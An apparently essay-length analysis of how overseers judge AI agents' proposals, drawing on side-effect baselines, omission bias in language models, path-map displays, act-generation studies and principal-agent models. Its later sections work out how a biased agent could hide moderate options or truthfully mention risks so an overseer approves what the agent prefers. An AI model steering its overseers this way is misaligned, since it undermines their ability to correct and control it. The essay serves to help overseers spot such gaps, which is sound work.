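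Kartik and colleagues also find that the proposer offers less choice when the two parties are more likely to agree, because it has less reason to fear a refusal. By that logic, an agent whose users approve nearly everything has little reason to offer them a menu. But Claude Code offers menus partly because Anthropic trains Claude to ask questions when a task is ambiguous. The mode in which most new sessions now start, however, also nudges the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions, so its users probably see fewer menus as well as fewer permission prompts.

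### Several meanings of "no action"

The model treats doing nothing as a single outcome, 4 or 1. Research on the side effects of AI systems shows that it can mean several things. One approach in this field subtracts a penalty from an agent's reward for changing the world more than its task requires. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the result as

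reward − β · d(*s*; *s*′)

where *s* is the state of the world after the agent's action, *s*′ is a baseline state to compare it with, d measures the difference, and β sets how much the difference counts. The baseline plays the role of a foil, and researchers have proposed at least three versions of it.

Suppose an agent took over a moving car from its driver an hour ago and now, on a motorway, asks the overseer for permission to change lanes. If she refuses, what is the lane change being compared with?

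- With the starting state as the baseline, it is the car as it was an hour ago, many miles back. The whole journey counts as a change.
- With never having acted as the baseline, it depends on what "never" covers. If nobody had switched the agent on, the driver would still be driving. If the agent had taken over and then done nothing, the car would have crashed an hour ago.
- With stopping now as the baseline, the agent has driven normally up to this moment and then lets go of the controls. The car crashes within seconds.

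The overseer presumably wants the agent to carry on with the task but leave out this one action, rather than do any of these. For the car, that means staying in its lane and continuing to drive. Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road as a better baseline for a car, but point out that such a baseline is hard to define in a way that works for every task. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, consider the problem unsolved for any task that needs continuous control.

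A poor baseline can make careless behaviour look harmless. Krakovna and colleagues imagine an agent that spills coffee in a car on a winding road. If the baseline is to stop steering, the agent is not penalized for the spill, because the car would have crashed and the coffee would have spilled anyway. Tonight's migration can look harmless for the same reason when the overseer can compare it only with a full disk.

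Their experiments in small simulated worlds show that the choice of baseline also changes what agents do. In one world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry customer. Under most of the penalties that used the starting state as the baseline, the agent took the dish off the belt, because eating the sushi would permanently change the world. In another, the agent earns a reward for saving a vase from falling off a belt. Under several penalties whose baseline was the agent never having acted, it saved the vase, collected the reward and put the vase back on the belt, because the vase would have broken without the agent.

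Using "stopping now" as the baseline avoids both problems but has its own. Lindner and colleagues retell the example of an agent that goes shopping and leaves the front door open, and the wind knocks over a vase. If designers compare each action with stopping at that moment and project the results forward, the agent is penalized for the broken vase when it opens the door. The penalty is the same whether or not it then closes the door, so it has no reason to close it. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) recommends using "never having acted" as the baseline for this kind of reason. *Low impact agency* (2023) objects that an agent which has already had a large effect would then try to reverse it, whatever harm the reversal caused.

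An overseer's "no" is similarly ambiguous. Suppose Claude Code is halfway through reorganising a project and asks to delete an old folder. A refusal could mean that it should put everything back, stop with half the files moved, or finish the job and keep the folder. The agent will often do something like the last of these, since it sees the refusal and may adjust its approach. But a yes-or-no prompt doesn't tell the user that, so she doesn't know what she is comparing the deletion with. The agent could add, "If you refuse, I'll finish the reorganisation and leave the folder where it is." The alternative would still be a no-action default, but she would know what it involved.

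### Reasons to keep the default

Despite its faults, the no-action default has two advantages over the other sources of a foil. Anyone can compare an action with not taking it, so neither the overseer nor the agent has to think of an alternative. The agent also can't swap the default for a weaker comparison, such as running a migration at noon on a working day.

A permission request is also easy to understand, because the overseer only has to compare taking one action with not taking it. That is usually the right comparison for the actions she most needs to stop, such as mistakenly publishing a password or wiping a live database, since she doesn't need to consider better ways of doing them.

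Doing nothing also tends to preserve her options. She can refuse a deletion today and approve it tomorrow, but once she approves it, she may not be able to recover the files. In Anthropic's sample of nearly a million actions that agents took through its API, Claude judged only 0.8% to be irreversible. This suggests that overseers can undo most mistaken approvals too, so waiting helps mainly with a small share of actions. Waiting isn't always reversible either, since the database's disk will fill up if its overseer refuses every proposal for nine days.

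### A preference for inaction

A comparison that is always present may also carry more weight than it deserves. Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm caused by acting more harshly than equal harm caused by not acting. In research by Ritov and Baron, for example, people became more reluctant to vaccinate when the vaccine's risk was ambiguous.

Language models can have the same bias. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) gave eight models two versions each of 218 moral dilemmas. In one dilemma, a driver has hit and badly injured a deer, and a friend knows how to kill it humanely. In the first version, the friend waits for the driver's word, and the question is whether to have the friend do it. In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the question is whether to stop them.

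Answering "no" leaves the deer to suffer in the first version and lets it die quickly in the second. A model that answers "no" both times therefore consistently favours not intervening, rather than either outcome. The models did this in 6% to 55% of the dilemmas. Larger models did it less than smaller ones from the same family. The smaller Llama 3.1 model did it in 49% of the dilemmas and the larger one in 11%.

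A low rate of omission bias doesn't guarantee good judgement. Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest rate, but it answered "yes" to both versions in 23% of the dilemmas, which is a bias towards intervening.

These percentages overstate how common the bias is across dilemmas in general. Lee and colleagues selected cases on which simulated philosophers from five schools of ethics disagreed, and the average rate was 30% on those cases, compared with 12% on the ones they left out. Most of the eight models are also fairly old. Still, Lee and colleagues cite earlier work by Cheung, Maier and Lieder, who used 13 such pairs and found a stronger omission bias in language models than in people. A company that has one model review another model's actions, or advise the overseer on them, should therefore check for this bias.

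Lee and colleagues found that two obvious remedies raised the models' average rate of omission bias: telling them to imagine the situation with the opposite default before answering, and making them argue against their own first answer. The rate fell when the models reasoned step by step or stated a moral principle first, but they then also answered "yes" to both versions more often.

A preference for inaction may be compatible with users approving 97% of prompts, because the dilemmas involve choices that do harm either way, while most coding commands are routine. It is also unclear what counts as inaction here. The user asked for the work, so pressing "y" may feel like letting it continue, and refusing may feel like intervening.

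If an overseer is unsure about an action and does nothing, an agent that asks for permission waits, while one that works without prompts goes ahead. Anthropic's data suggest that people move from the first arrangement towards the second as they gain experience. New users let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions behind them do so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%, which means many of them are still watching.

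## A data-analysis agent that shows the paths it did not take

An agent that works without permission prompts still makes choices, and its overseer may see only the result. *Agentic Path Maps* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues, 2026) opens with an example of how this can go wrong.

A teacher asks an agent how much aquarium tickets would cost for six adults and 50 children aged seven to nine. She gives the ages because she expects children's tickets to be cheaper. The agent finds a price, and she checks that it matches the aquarium's website and fits her budget before telling the agent to buy the tickets. When the class arrives, she has to pay a surcharge because the agent had assumed all the children lived in the state.

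The price was task-valid, meaning it met every condition the teacher had stated. It wasn't user-valid, because it didn't fit facts about her class that she knew but hadn't thought to mention. Checking the agent's work again wouldn't have helped, since the agent had read the website correctly. She needed to compare its price with the price for a class that included children from out of state, but she didn't know that residence mattered. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues point out that even an agent that always finds a task-valid answer can fail to meet the user's needs.

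The agent could have stopped to ask where the children lived, but a complex task can involve dozens of such assumptions, and a user who has to confirm each one gains little from letting the agent work alone. The researchers propose that the agent finish the job first, then show what it would have found if it had chosen differently. They call this display an Agentic Path Map, where a path is a set of decisions that leads to one outcome. The teacher would have seen a second price before she paid and could have picked the right one without having to think of the question.

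### Nine defensible answers to one question

Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested the idea on data analysis, where the outcomes are numbers and reasonable choices can lead to very different results. Suppose an analyst wants to know whether having children affects how often people have extramarital affairs. She has to choose a statistical model, the other variables to adjust for (the covariates) and a definition of outliers. Statisticians call these branching choices the "garden of forking paths". In a multiverse analysis, they run many defensible combinations of these choices and compare the results.

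The study used nine analyses of the data on affairs and nine of a dataset on fights between groups of capuchin monkeys. The monkey analyses tested whether a group's size affects its chance of winning. In both datasets, some results were positive and others negative. Expert analysts had specified the analyses for BLADE, an earlier benchmark, and an AI agent called DataVoyager carried them out.

The 48 participants knew some statistics but not enough to create a multiverse analysis themselves. Each worked on both datasets, seeing a single analysis for one and several for the other. The single analysis was always the one with the lowest or the highest result. For the other dataset, half the participants saw all nine analyses and half saw the three with the lowest, median and highest results. The researchers told participants the results were AI-generated.

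Before seeing any results, participants marked on a scale what they thought the relationship most likely was. They marked it again afterwards, with the results out of sight. The main measure was how far the results had moved them:

Weight of Advice = (final belief − initial belief) / (displayed result − initial belief)

Suppose a participant starts at 0, which means no relationship, sees a result of 2 and ends at 1.2. Her Weight of Advice is 1.2 / 2 = 0.6. A value of 0 would mean she ignored the result, and 1 would mean she adopted it completely. When a participant saw several results, the researchers used the one she had moved towards. They count a high weight on an extreme result as overreliance, because the other analyses of the same data were also defensible.

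### What changed when people saw several paths

The table compares people's responses to several analyses with their responses to one.

| Measure | Average change | Effect size | Interval for the effect size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of Advice on an extreme result | −0.28 | −0.63 | −0.99 to −0.24 |
| Distance between final belief and the median result | −0.95 | −0.38 | −0.76 to 0.00 |
| Width of the range that people considered plausible | +0.02 | 0.09 | −0.23 to 0.39 |
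| Time spent on the results | +138 seconds | 0.96 | 0.68 to 1.25 |
| Mental load from the difficulty of the task | +0.67 points out of 9 | 0.40 | 0.10 to 0.70 |
| Mental load from the way the screen presented it | +0.41 points | 0.31 | −0.06 to 0.67 |
| Mental effort that helps learning | +0.18 points | 0.17 | −0.17 to 0.50 |

A drop of 0.28 would take the participant in the example from 1.2 to about 0.64, so the effect is big enough to matter. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues call it very large, but they use thresholds that psychologists proposed for correlations. Judging by the raw changes, their effect sizes are comparable to the *d* in Buçinca and colleagues' exercise experiment, so .63 is medium to large.

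The researchers also made the single result as misleading as they could. If an agent chose the median analysis, its users would end up much closer to the median even without seeing alternatives. The experiment is therefore good evidence that people anchor on the path they see, but it doesn't measure how far an ordinary agent's choice would mislead them. The researchers also excluded Weights of Advice below −0.5 or above 1.5, which they hadn't planned when they registered the study.

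I find the third row of the table the most surprising. People who have seen defensible analyses disagree about whether an effect is positive or negative should be less certain than people who have seen only one analysis. Their final beliefs were closer to the middle than those of people who saw a single extreme analysis, but the range they considered plausible was hardly any wider.

Showing nine paths instead of three seemed to help a little more. The weight on extreme results fell further (−0.20) and beliefs moved closer to the median (−0.24), but both intervals run from about −0.8 to +0.3, so the real difference could be zero. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that a sample of three may be a good compromise. The overseer would have less to look at, but the agent would do almost as much computing, because it has to run all nine analyses to find the lowest, median and highest results.

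An answer near the median may not be the right one. The teacher needs the ticket price that fits her class, not the median price. The participants had no private knowledge that made one analysis right for them, so the experiment didn't test whether people can find the user-valid path on a map.

The participants' accounts of what they did suggest that some people would struggle. Seven said they became more uncertain and five relied on the median, but four looked for the one "correct" analysis. One chose the analysis that best matched their own beliefs. Two others worried about p-hacking, which is running different analyses until one gives the desired result. An overseer who already wants the migration to happen tonight could likewise use a map to pick the path that supports her.

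About two-thirds of the participants preferred the display with several paths. Some said it gave them more control, and one liked not having to rely on the AI's method as "the only way to do it". Two wanted the agent to mark the path it recommended. Marking it would make a crowded display easier to read, but might bring back the anchoring the display is meant to reduce.

### Asking people what they would try next

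After each dataset, the researchers asked participants what they would try next. Only six of the 48 named a specific alternative: four suggested a covariate and two a statistical model. Another ten said they would change the covariates or the model but didn't say how. One of them wanted to try other approaches but added, "I'm not sure what exactly those would entail."

This is the study's most important finding for the choice of foil, because an overseer has to think of X before asking "Why not X?" The participants mostly didn't think of the alternatives themselves, although they knew enough statistics to follow them when they saw them.

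One weakness of this finding is that "What would you try next?" doesn't directly ask for an alternative to the agent's choices, so some participants may have had one in mind and talked about something else. Psychologists in the 1980s asked for alternatives more directly and paid people for their answers.

### Two or three good ideas out of 25

The psychologist Charles Gettys and his colleagues at the University of Oklahoma studied act generation, their term for thinking of possible actions before choosing one. They published the main experiments as *An evaluation of human act generation performance* (Gettys, Pliske and colleagues, 1987). An earlier report, *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983), describes these experiments and the laboratory's other work.

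In one experiment, students imagined that they represented the student body on a committee dealing with the university's parking shortage. They could take as long as they liked and wrote down every idea they had. The researchers pooled everyone's ideas and sorted them into a tree, with broad strategies as limbs and particular actions as branches. Other people then judged whether the ideas were feasible and how useful they would be, with the best idea scoring 100.

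The typical student had 11.2 ideas, but only two or three of them scored above 45. The pooled tree contained 25 ideas that good. Gettys reports that 63% of students thought of one of the ten best ideas, a high-rise car park, which the student newspaper was discussing at the time. Each of the other nine occurred to no more than 10% of students, and the best one, improving the local trolley and bus services, occurred to only 7%.

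An overseer doesn't need 25 alternatives to judge a plan, because one strong one may be enough to show that the agent's proposal is poor. But people were no better at thinking of the strongest option than at thinking of most of the others, and the one good idea that most of them had was already in the news.

Low motivation doesn't seem to be the cause. In a follow-up, one group could earn up to $1 for each good idea and another got 50 cents for every idea, whatever its quality. The group paid for quality did about as well as the unpaid group, and the group paid for quantity did only slightly better. People in all three groups still had about two or three good ideas each. A second task, finding somewhere to live for a penniless friend from Canada, gave very similar results.

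The researchers then asked the students how many good ideas they had missed. The median answers were between 2.5 and 3, but the true number was more than 20. Gettys compares this to high blood pressure, which patients don't notice, and says people should be more worried than they are. He thinks people judge how complete their list is by trying to add to it, but an option that didn't come to mind when they wrote the list probably won't come to mind when they check it.

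If he is right, a careful overseer can't protect herself just by asking whether she has forgotten anything. She may look for alternatives to tonight's migration, think of migrating on Sunday instead, and feel sure she has covered the serious ones.

Waiting a week didn't help much in these experiments, because students who came back to a problem mostly produced small variations on their earlier ideas. Students who discussed a problem in pairs did no better than one working alone, but pooling the ideas of two students who had worked separately did help. A company that wants a second opinion on its agent's plans might therefore get more from asking two engineers separately than from asking them together.

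### Whether experts do better

Most of the students in these experiments weren't experts on parking, and the people who saw the path maps were novices too. An overseer who knows her field may think of more alternatives.

Engelmann and Gettys (1983), in *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, asked 12 psychology graduate students how their department could keep attracting good graduate students, a problem they knew well. They averaged 26 distinct ideas each, about twice as many as students had produced in the parking experiment. But the graduate students also beat undergraduates on a problem where their expertise should have helped little, and they scored about twice as high on a test of divergent thinking, which measures how many uses people can find for an everyday object. Their advantage may have come from this ability rather than from knowing the subject, and the researchers consider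 the effect of expertise unsettled.

Experts did poorly at a closely related task. Car mechanics and university curriculum advisers listed possible explanations for information in their own fields, and Engelmann and Gettys report that the experts' lists were nearly as incomplete as those of non-experts. A database engineer presumably knows more than a novice about freeing disk space, but she may not think of it while reading an agent's well-argued plan for a migration.

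### Lists that look complete

People also have trouble noticing what is missing when someone else supplies the options. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the ways a system could fail into a few categories. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (2012, first published in 1978) studied whether people notice when such a tree is incomplete.

In one experiment, experienced mechanics looked at a fault tree for a car that won't start. The tree had seven branches, including the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". They imagined 100 such cars and estimated how many had each kind of fault. Another group of mechanics did the same with a tree missing three of the branches.

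Removing a branch from a diagram doesn't make the fault rarer, so the second group should have moved all the missing cases to "all other problems". Heuer (1999), in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, a book for CIA analysts, reports that this category grew only half as much as it should have. If the missing branches accounted for 40 of the 100 cars, the mechanics would have added only about 20 to "all other problems" and shared the rest among the faults they could see. People who weren't mechanics missed even more.

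The "all other problems" branch is a lot like the "Other" box in Claude Code's menus. If people treat the two alike, an overseer who reads a menu will probably underestimate the chance that the best option is missing from it.

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, test three possible reasons for this underestimation:

- **Availability.** The missing causes don't come to mind.
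- **Ambiguity.** It isn't clear which category a cause belongs to, so people may count a missing cause under a branch that is still there.
- **Credibility.** People trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important.

These reasons would call for different remedies. An overseer who can't think of the log files needs a reminder. If she assumes that the agent would have listed any serious option, telling her how it chose which options to list may be enough.

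### How one alternative affects the search for others

An overseer who states her foil spares the agent from guessing it, but committing to one contrast may make her more likely to miss other patterns. *The surprising consequences of engaging in contrastive explanation* (2020) describes an experiment in which 340 adults could discover patterns that predicted an outcome, though not perfectly. Some patterns concerned who performed an action, others concerned what the action was done to, and the best predictions required noticing more than one kind. People who committed to explaining one of these contrasts were worse at discovering the other patterns.

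The same may happen to an overseer who asks "Why tonight rather than Sunday?" She will learn about the billing job and the engineers on duty, but thinking about timing may make her less likely to wonder whether the company needs a new machine at all. This could happen even though she chose the foil herself and the agent answered honestly. It is only an extrapolation, because the participants were looking for patterns, not judging an agent's proposal.

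An alternative that someone else supplies can also steer people's thinking. In another of the Oklahoma experiments, students had to guess what kind of place "area X" was. They knew that most people spend only a short time there, that it has unusual smells and that it is open only during business hours. Students who first saw the suggestion "bakery" tended to add places such as restaurants and flower shops, while those who first saw "dump" were more likely to think of chemical plants and sewage works.

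The effect depended on how obvious the suggestion was. A suggestion that fitted the interpretation most students would have reached anyway changed their answers very little, but one based on a rarer interpretation led to many more answers of that kind. A foil the overseer would have thought of herself, such as Sunday, may therefore do little to widen her search, while an unexpected one could start her on a new line of thought.

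The researchers also asked some students to find an explanation that fitted the facts "for another reason" than the suggested one. Among those who managed it, the suggestion's influence almost disappeared. An overseer could similarly ask, "If we weren't allowed to move the database, how else could we deal with the disk?"

The wording of an alternative matters too. Students working on a shortage problem like the parking one could usually turn a general strategy into particular actions, but they rarely recognised the general strategy behind a particular action, so they didn't find other actions of the same kind.

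This suggests an easy improvement to menus. If an agent writes "We could add space or store less" instead of just adding "buy a bigger disk" to the list, its overseer may think of the log files even if the agent hasn't. The maps in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' study already do this partly, because they group alternatives under the decision they belong to, such as which covariates to include. A reader can see that there was a decision to make and might think of an option that isn't listed.

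### Who draws the map

Experts specified all the analyses in the path-map study, so the results show how people respond to a good map. An agent that draws its own map can include only the decisions it identified. If the agent buying aquarium tickets doesn't find that residents pay a different price, residence won't appear on its map and the teacher will be no better off. The map for the database might include which night to migrate and which method to use, but leave out whether to migrate at all.

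Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues recognise this problem and suggest judging agents by how much of the task-valid set their maps cover. This is feasible for a benchmark like BLADE, where experts have already listed the defensible choices. It will be much harder for a task nobody has done before, because someone must first work out what a complete map would contain.

Even if the agent maps every path, there may be too many to show. Four decisions with three options each give 81 paths, and many tasks involve more decisions. The agent then has to choose a sample, which brings back the question of who picks the foils. When the outcomes are numbers, it can show the lowest, the median and the highest. Database plans have no single order, since one may be faster, another safer and a third cheaper.

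Some paths are also hard to compare without taking them. An agent can easily run nine analyses of the same data or look up two ticket prices. For the database migration, the agent's map would have to rely on forecasts. The study didn't measure how much effort it takes to produce the alternatives, and the researchers say this needs more research, especially for purchases and irreversible actions.

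The people who specified the nine analyses also had no stake in what the participants concluded. But an agent with a reason to prefer one path could fill its map with weak alternatives.

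## A model of an expert who hides options from the person in charge

An AI agent that wanted to steer its overseer would have to decide which alternatives to hide. Auster and Pavoni (2024), in *Optimal delegation and information transmission under limited awareness*, work out what it should hide. Their paper is about people and firms, such as a purchasing manager who knows the market better than the executive who sets the spending rules. The executive is the principal, who is in charge, and the manager is the agent, who knows more about both the task and the options and wants something slightly different.

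The principal in this model can permit or forbid any option she knows exists, whereas Romer and Rosenthal's voters could imagine a better budget but had no way to propose it.

### Not knowing that there is something to ask

Pram and Schipper (2025), in *Efficient Mechanisms under Unawareness*, illustrate unawareness with a building project. A contractor tells a client that digging near the railway station may or may not turn up an unexploded bomb from the Second World War. Strictly speaking, this gives her no information, because it is true whatever happens. But if she had never thought of bombs, she can now ask how likely one is and what the delay would cost.

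Unawareness also removes a pressure that normally makes people disclose information. Buyers who know that a product has a quality rating suspect that the rating is bad if the seller doesn't show it. Sellers with decent ratings therefore show them, which makes buyers even more suspicious of sellers who don't. *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) considers a buyer who doesn't know that ratings exist. This buyer's beliefs don't change when the seller shows no rating, so a seller with a below-average rating does best not to show it.

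The overseer of the database is in the same position if she has never thought of deleting the old log files. She isn't suspicious when the agent leaves out that option, because she doesn't notice that it's missing.

### The order of moves

Auster and Pavoni's model has three steps:

1. The agent reveals as many new options as it likes. The principal now knows these as well as the ones she knew before.
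2. She decides which options to permit.
3. The agent learns the state, meaning the facts that determine which option is best, and picks one of the permitted options.

The person in charge delegates the final choice because only the agent will know the state. The agent reveals options before it learns the state, so she can't infer anything about the state from what it reveals.

The important assumption is that she can permit only options she can name. If she instead listed what she forbids and allowed everything else, the agent would have no reason to tell her anything, because it could already use every option she hadn't heard of. A company that gives an AI agent a list of forbidden commands has this problem. With a list of permitted commands, the agent has to mention a command to get permission for it.

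The same limit applies to questions, since she can't ask "Why not that one?" about an option she can't name.

### A worked example

Suppose the overseer lets the agent buy a storage plan for the company. The state is how much extra storage the company will need, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1 terabyte. The overseer wants a plan of that size. The agent wants 0.2 terabytes more, perhaps because its developers rewarded it for never running out of space. Each party's loss is the square of the difference between the plan's size and the size that party wants.

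If she knows every plan on the market, she should permit all sizes up to 0.80. The agent then buys its own ideal when the need is below 0.60 and the 0.80 plan when the need is higher. When losses are squared, the best single plan for a range of needs is their average, and needs between 0.60 and 1 average 0.80. This limit therefore best balances the risk of the agent overshooting against the risk of leaving the company short.

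Now suppose she doesn't know about any plan between 0.70 and 0.88. The agent doesn't tell her about those plans, but it does tell her about the 0.88 plan, which she would have forbidden if she had known everything. She has to decide whether to permit nothing above 0.70 or to permit 0.88 as well.

If she permits the 0.88 plan, the agent will switch to it from the 0.70 plan when its ideal is closer to 0.88, which happens when the need is above 0.59. Needs between 0.59 and 1 average 0.795. The 0.88 plan is closer to that average (0.085 away) than the 0.70 plan is (0.095 away), so she permits it.

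| What she permits | Her expected loss | The agent's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Everything up to 0.80 (she knows all the plans) | 0.0293 | 0.0213 |
| Everything up to 0.70, and 0.88 | 0.0309 | 0.0114 |
| Everything up to 0.70 only | 0.0317 | 0.0417 |
| Everything up to 0.70, and 0.80 (someone has told her about it) | 0.0294 | 0.0214 |

The agent cuts its own loss almost in half by hiding the moderate plans, and raises hers by about 5%. She chooses correctly among the options she has, since refusing 0.88 would make her loss larger. The agent doesn't lie to her either. If she asks "Why 0.88 rather than 0.70?", it can truthfully answer that 0.70 would often be too small.

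Hiding plans also hurts the agent, because it sometimes wants a plan it has hidden. When the company needs 0.55 terabytes, the agent would like a plan of 0.75 but has to settle for 0.70. But losses are squared, so a small miss does little harm, and the agent gains much more from having 0.88 available when the need is high.

The gap from 0.70 to 0.88 is only an illustration. By Auster and Pavoni's formula, the agent would do best to hide everything between about 0.63 and 0.97. The person in charge would then have an expected loss of 0.0363. The agent's expected loss would be 0.0073, about a third of what the agent lost when she knew every option. She still gains from delegating, because if she had to pick one size herself, the best choice, 0.50, would give her an expected loss of 0.083.

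### Why one moderate option makes such a difference

If someone tells her about just the 0.80 plan, she permits it instead of 0.88, and her expected loss falls almost to what it would be if she knew every plan (last row of the table).

If the principal knows about 0.80 from the start, the agent does best to reveal everything. It can no longer get permission for anything larger, so hiding smaller plans would only leave it fewer options. The agent hides an option if knowing about it would make the principal refuse one the agent likes more, an effect Auster and Pavoni call crowding out.

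This makes it hard to judge a list of alternatives by its length. The agent in the example reveals every plan below 0.70 and every plan from 0.88 up, so its list could be very long and still omit the plans in between. An overseer would do better to look for a gap between the cautious options and the drastic ones. If the database agent offers only to compress a few files or move everything to a new machine, she should ask what options lie between them.

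The argument also works with three separate options instead of a continuous scale. Auster and Pavoni show that the agent can gain from hiding the middle one if the three are close enough together, the principal starts out unaware of them, and the large one is at least as close to her ideal limit as the small one.

The model applies only when the options have an order that matters to both parties. Storage plans have one, but the ways of dealing with a full disk don't, so an overseer may not see a gap where an option was left out. Size, though, is so easy to describe that a real overseer could write "any plan up to 0.80" without knowing which plans exist. Auster and Pavoni reply that such indirect descriptions may help or hurt her, depending on details she is unaware of. For storage plans the description would clearly help, so the model fits better where she has no such simple measure.

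It also matters that she is unaware of the middle plans, not just unsure whether anyone sells them. If she could describe every size and was unsure only which ones were available, she would permit every size up to her limit, regardless of what the agent had revealed.

### Choosing from a menu

In the 2024 model, the principal permits a set of options and the agent picks one later, but a user who answers a menu in Claude Code picks the option herself. *Limited Awareness and Financial Intermediation* (Auster and Pavoni, 2022) includes a version like the menu case, in which a bank or broker shows an investor some products and she chooses one before either of them learns the state.

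In the storage example, the overseer's ideal plan is 0.50 and the agent's is 0.70. If the agent hides every plan between 0.30 and 0.70, those two are the closest remaining to her ideal. They are equally good for her, but the agent can make sure she picks 0.70 by also hiding plans slightly below 0.30. The agent then gets exactly what it wants, while her expected loss rises from 0.083 to 0.123. In this example, choosing from the agent's menu herself leaves her worse off than delegating the choice did.

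### What Italian investors reported

Auster and Pavoni's 2022 paper also tests the model's predictions with an online survey of 1,362 Italian retail investors. The investors described a financial product they had bought or a loan they had taken out between 2007 and 2017. If the model is right, people who know less about finance should get shorter menus with more extreme products.

The researchers measured financial knowledge with 17 items, including some test questions. They measured how extreme a menu was by asking people how far they agreed with two statements, one of which was that they had seen very few products with intermediate risk and return. The results fit the predictions:

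- Investors whose knowledge score was one standard deviation higher reported menus that were about a quarter of a standard deviation less extreme.
- They also reported offers of roughly 20% more products, after adjustments for wealth, education, attitude to risk and the type of product they bought.
- Less knowledgeable investors bought products that were harder to turn back into cash, and that they themselves described as riskier and more exotic.

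The survey is decent evidence that less knowledgeable customers get narrower menus, but it is weak evidence about why, and it doesn't show that anyone hid products from them. It relies on people's memories of offers from up to ten years earlier, and well-informed customers may get longer menus because they ask for more. The statement about intermediate products is also an odd test of unawareness, because it includes "I would have liked to see more products of this kind". Someone who agrees can at least imagine such products, although she may have learned about them after the purchase.

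According to the 2022 paper, regulators needn't teach investors about every product, because publicising one product close to the limit that a fully aware investor would set is enough to make banks reveal the rest. A company could do the same for its overseers by adding one well-chosen moderate option to its maintenance handbook, but someone at the company would first have to know which option to add.

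### Letting the agent propose options later

So far the principal has fixed her list before the agent learns the state. Auster and Pavoni also consider a more flexible contract, in which the agent can propose a new option after learning the state, and the principal can accept it or keep to the original list. This is closer to how people use coding agents, which ask for further permissions as they work.

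Suppose the agent has hidden the plans between 0.70 and 0.88, and the company turns out to need 0.60 terabytes. The agent would then prefer a plan of 0.80. If it couldn't make later proposals, it would have to choose between 0.70 and 0.88, and would buy 0.88. Because it can, it proposes 0.80, which is better for both parties than 0.88.

Some later proposals are bad for her. If the company needs 0.52, the agent proposes 0.72, when it would otherwise have bought 0.70, which suits her better. She can't tell the bad proposals from the good ones, because she has only just heard of the 0.72 plan and doesn't know that the agent could have proposed 0.71 or 0.73. She can infer only that it prefers 0.72 to everything on her list. A fully aware principal would work out that the company needs exactly 0.52 and would want a smaller plan.

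On average, she still gains by saying yes. Her expected loss falls from 0.0309 to 0.0304, and the agent's falls from 0.0114 to 0.0109. Her ignorance helps a little here, because the agent can propose the option that fits the facts without revealing so much that she rejects it.

But this comparison holds the hidden options fixed. An agent that expects to be able to propose options later has less reason to reveal them at the start. In the model, it does best by hiding as much as it can around 0.80, so that she permits the largest possible plan. It then proposes options from that gap when it needs them.

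Whether later proposals help her overall depends on how much she knew at first. In this example, they help if she already knows a plan within about 0.24 of 0.80. Suppose she knows no plan between 0.50 and 1.10. If the agent can't propose anything later, it reveals some of the plans in that range, and her expected loss is 0.0363. If it can make later proposals, it reveals none of those plans at first, she permits 1.10, and her expected loss rises to 0.0383.

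An overseer who knows her field fairly well can therefore let an agent bring up new options as it works, but one who knows little may be better off if the agent has to lay out its alternatives before it starts.

### What carries over to AI agents

The 2024 model assumes that a biased agent knows which options the principal is unaware of and reveals options to suit itself. The model provides no evidence that AI agents behave this way. An AI agent may leave out the log files because it didn't think of them, just as most of Gettys's students didn't think of better bus services.

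If the overseer has never heard of the plans between 0.70 and 0.88, she permits 0.88 and her expected loss is 0.0309, whether the agent hid those plans or never found them. The remedy differs, however, because a better search for alternatives would help an agent that overlooks options but would give a biased agent more options to hide.

Auster and Pavoni also point out that the mathematics applies when the principal knows about an option but can't use it unless the agent makes it available. An overseer may know that engineers can copy a database while it runs, but if the agent has only written a script for the shutdown, she can't approve the other method tonight.

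The model assumes that the principal fully understands an option once she hears about it, and this may be the assumption that fits AI oversight worst. When she learns of the 0.80 plan, she immediately knows what it is worth to her. An overseer who hears "we could copy the database while it keeps running" may have no idea whether that is safe, and might have to ask the agent.

*Incorporating Unawareness into Contract Theory* (Filiz-Ozbay, 2011) gives an example of how an expert could exploit this. A woman owns something worth 1,000 and knows it could suffer damage costing 100. She has never thought of a second kind of damage, which would cost 900 and has a 1% chance. Her insurer mentions it, and she comes to believe its chance is 99%. She then pays a premium of about 896 for cover that costs the insurer 108 on average.

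The insurer in this example profits by telling the buyer something true. Filiz-Ozbay thinks a more careful buyer would resist, because if the large damage really were that likely, the insurer would have earned more by keeping quiet. But working this out takes some thought. An agent seeking approval for tonight's migration could truthfully mention that old disks sometimes fail without warning, and leave the overseer to overestimate how often.

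### Whether a rival would name the missing option

An overseer who can't think of the missing option could ask someone else to look for it. In the storage example, a rival would only have to say "There is a 0.80 plan," but the rival needs to know about the plan and have a reason to mention it.

Economists have found several conditions under which competition does lead experts to reveal options they would otherwise hide. In the 2022 model of financial advice, an investor meets either one adviser or two. If she meets two, she learns from both but hires the one who told her about more products. The advisers share a bias and don't want her to know about moderate products, but each may have to mention them to avoid losing her business. They hide less as the chance that she has met a second adviser rises.

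At intermediate levels of competition, some advisers disclose everything, while others hide a large range of products and hope that the investor has no one else to ask. When competition is strong enough, all advisers disclose everything, provided that a fully informed investor is still worth having as a client. If she isn't, some products stay hidden however strong the competition is.

This result depends on how the investor picks an adviser. An overseer who picked the AI agent with the shortest answer, or the one that agreed with her, would give agents no reason to compete by revealing options.

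Filiz-Ozbay's insurers also tell customers more when they compete. With several insurers, all of them may offer full cover for every kind of damage at a price that leaves no profit, but in some cases they may still offer contracts that leave out certain damages. Filiz-Ozbay can guarantee that customers learn something new only if one of the damages they haven't thought of is costly enough.

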